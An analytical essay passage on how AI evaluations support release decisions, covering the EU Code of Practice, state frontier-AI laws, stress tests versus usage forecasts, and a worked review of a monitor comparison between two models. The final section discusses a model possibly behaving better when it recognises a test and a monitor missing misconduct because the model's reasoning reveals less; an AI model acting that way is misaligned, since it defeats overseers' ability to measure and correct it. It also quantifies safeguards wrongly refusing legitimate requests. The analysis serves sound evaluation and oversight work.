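The aviation approach works better for a company that builds a narrow product on someone else's model. An airline's booking assistant has a limited job and a fixed set of tools, so the airline can list the conditions of use, test them and block most other requests. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a similar division of work, in which the provider supplies evidence of the model's abilities and known limitations, and the organisation using the model has to justify applying that evidence to its own case.

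### What the rules require

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the most detailed requirements on external validity. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most advanced models. Companies sign the code voluntarily and can then use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

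Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks on a similar scale. Their evaluations need external validity, which here means that the results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A company can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world.

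The Code comes close to requiring representative settings. Testers have to match the expected context of use, including the software and tools around the model, and the skill of the attackers in each risk scenario. They also have to test safeguards under attack. But the Code doesn't require the mix of questions in a test to match the mix in real use. That is reasonable for weapons and cyberattacks, because the relevant requests are a tiny share of ordinary traffic.

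The requirements on usage data are looser. Before release, a company has to describe how people have used the model and are expected to use it, and state its uncertainties and assumptions about that use. After release, it has to monitor the model, but it chooses which methods to use. Suggested methods include user feedback and privacy-preserving analysis of logs.

No provision requires a company to publish a forecast rate and compare it with the actual rate. The closest rule requires safety margins to allow for uncertainties such as the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A company can hardly know that accuracy unless it has checked earlier assessments against what happened. It must also update its report if the model's use changes materially or if new developments seriously undermine the external validity of its tests. For its most capable models, it must normally do so at least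 every six months.

The company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, under criteria that it wrote, and doesn't need official approval to release the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that companies have to set these criteria in advance, which makes it harder to relax them just before a release. The company must give its report to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If it supplies an interim report by then, it can deliver the full one up to 15 business days later, so the public may have the model before officials have all the evidence.

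The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) relies on disclosure. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, developers of frontier models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, as well as reports on their models' capabilities, intended uses, risk assessments and any third-party evaluations. Large developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill. Intended use can differ a great deal from actual use, as OpenAI found when people began asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

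New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois goes further on outside checks with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

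In these accounts, the duties under the three state laws are publication, incident reporting and audits. None of these duties requires representative tests, samples of real use, a comparison of forecasts with results after release, or an official's approval before release. Incident reports will reveal some severe failures, but they can't show how often a common, moderate harm occurs. If the Illinois auditors check whether developers follow their own frameworks, they will examine whether tests are representative only where a framework commits the developer to representative tests.

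For developers who want to do more, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may improve internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, the same qualities the EU Code requires.

### Is the worst case enough?

The best argument for relying on stress tests is mathematical. With h for failure rates and P for shares of real use, as before:

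Σ P(x) h(x) ≤ max h(x)

The average can't exceed the worst case, so if testers could find the worst case and it was tolerable, the developer wouldn't need to know anything about P. This reasoning works for some dangerous abilities. For example, a model that can't design a working weapon even with expert help won't do so for an ordinary user.

The worst case is of little use for judging common failures, because almost any model will insult someone if a tester tries hard enough. The worst-case probability of failure is then close to 1 for almost every model, and the developer still needs to know how often the failure will occur. Testers also find only the worst of the cases they try. OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update concentrated on malicious users and missed a harm that ordinary users encountered.

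A release decision also has to account for how often safeguards refuse legitimate requests, which a stress test doesn't measure. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is an attack, and that a safeguard blocks 95% of attacks and wrongly refuses 0.5% of legitimate requests. Out of a million requests, it will block 950 attacks and refuse 4,995 legitimate requests. That may be acceptable if the attacks seek help with biological weapons, but not if they seek rude jokes.

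### The case for forecasts

OpenAI argues that replaying real conversations makes it easier to find problems nobody expected, because a developer can cover more situations by running more replays instead of writing more tests. Replay also produces forecasts of real use that the developer can check after release. Developers can't check a stress-test score this way because it isn't a forecast of real use.

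Critics can reply that there is little reason yet to trust the forecasts, because the ones OpenAI made before GPT-5.4's release did not clearly beat the assumption that nothing would change. OpenAI also did not expect its replay experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, a failure at that rate would occur 12,500 times a day. OpenAI calls replay a complement to stress tests, and in June 2026 it was still using its set of challenging prompts in launch decisions.

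A claim about how often a fairly common harm will occur requires a usage-based forecast, because stress tests cannot estimate that rate. Such a forecast does not justify dropping tests of dangerous abilities or safeguards.

### When the next model is more capable

A more serious objection to both methods is that older models shaped the recorded conversations and the stress tests, while a more capable model may attract new requests and behave in new ways. Uuk and colleagues similarly argue that weak evidence of loss-of-control risk in today's models does not rule out a serious risk in more capable ones.

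Developers can measure how much this matters for small improvements, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4. But the modest error it found between two similar models can't support a forecast across a large jump in ability.

One remedy is to release the model in stages. The EU Code lists gradual expansion of access, based on monitoring, as a possible safeguard. A developer could give a new agent to a few thousand customers, measure what they ask and how the agent behaves, and widen access only if the results match the forecast. The developer would then have recent evidence from each stage when deciding whether to begin the next.

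Evidence from past use is reliable only for harms that people can detect and undo. Uuk and colleagues warn that incidents in the most severe scenarios may be impossible to detect, trace to a cause or recover from. A developer can't learn the rate of such a harm by waiting for it to happen. It has to rely on pre-release tests of the model's abilities and safeguards, with a wide safety margin, and on limits to what the model can access.

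### One claim reviewed

The replay of Codex tasks in the GPT-6 Astra system card shows how such a review might go. On the same 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged seriously objectionable actions in 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's continuations and 34 of Astra's, a 53% drop.

The count directly establishes that this monitor flagged Astra less often on these tasks. The broader claim that Astra will take fewer such actions in real Codex use also requires external validity, meaning that the result holds outside the test. This comparison alone can't establish that Astra is better aligned than Sol, because alignment is a construct that the count doesn't measure directly.

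The result comes from recorded Codex work, so it isn't evidence about ChatGPT conversations, agents that other companies build on Astra with different tools, or attackers. Even within Codex, people gave these tasks to earlier models, and they may trust Astra with longer or riskier jobs.

The sample is large enough for the comparison. Both models received the same tasks, so a difference in the mix of tasks can't explain the result. If the flags are independent, the 95% range for the fall is about 30% to 69%. Any kind of action that never appeared in Astra's runs could still occur in up to about one in 18,000 tasks, by the rule of three.

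The setting raises more doubt than the sample size, because Astra mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and may have recognised more. If Astra were as bad as Sol but behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, it would have had to recognise 53% of the tasks as tests to produce this result, more than five times the share in which it mentioned one.

The monitor could also have missed more of Astra's misconduct, because Astra's written reasoning reveals less. This would explain the whole difference only if the monitor missed 53% of the actions it would have caught in Sol. If both explanations hold, each effect can be much smaller. For example, if test recognition prevented 30% of the flagged actions and the monitor missed a third of the rest, Astra would have 0.70 × 0.67, or 47%, of Sol's flags, which is what OpenAI observed.

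OpenAI could test the explanation about the monitor without waiting for real use by hiding both models' written reasoning from the monitor and having it grade the same 54,218 pairs on their actions alone. If Astra's advantage largely disappeared, its less revealing reasoning would be a likely cause of that advantage. If the advantage remained, that explanation would be much weaker.

After release, OpenAI could run the monitor on the same number of real Astra sessions, drawn at random from the same kind of work. If the replay was accurate, OpenAI should expect about 34 flags, and more than 52 would be hard to explain by chance. Before looking at the data, the company should set that threshold and decide what it would do if Astra exceeded it, such as restricting the agent's permissions.

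The remaining doubt may not affect the decision. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests asking whether the same action is justified under each possibility that the evidence leaves open. If Sol's rate was acceptable, and Astra will do the same work with the same permissions, this evidence supports releasing Astra for that work whether its true rate is half of Sol's or equal to it. The evidence would not support giving Astra broader permissions or less supervision because it misbehaves half as often, since that decision would depend on the 53% figure being correct. Even at the measured rate, Astra would take about 630 serious actions in a million tasks.
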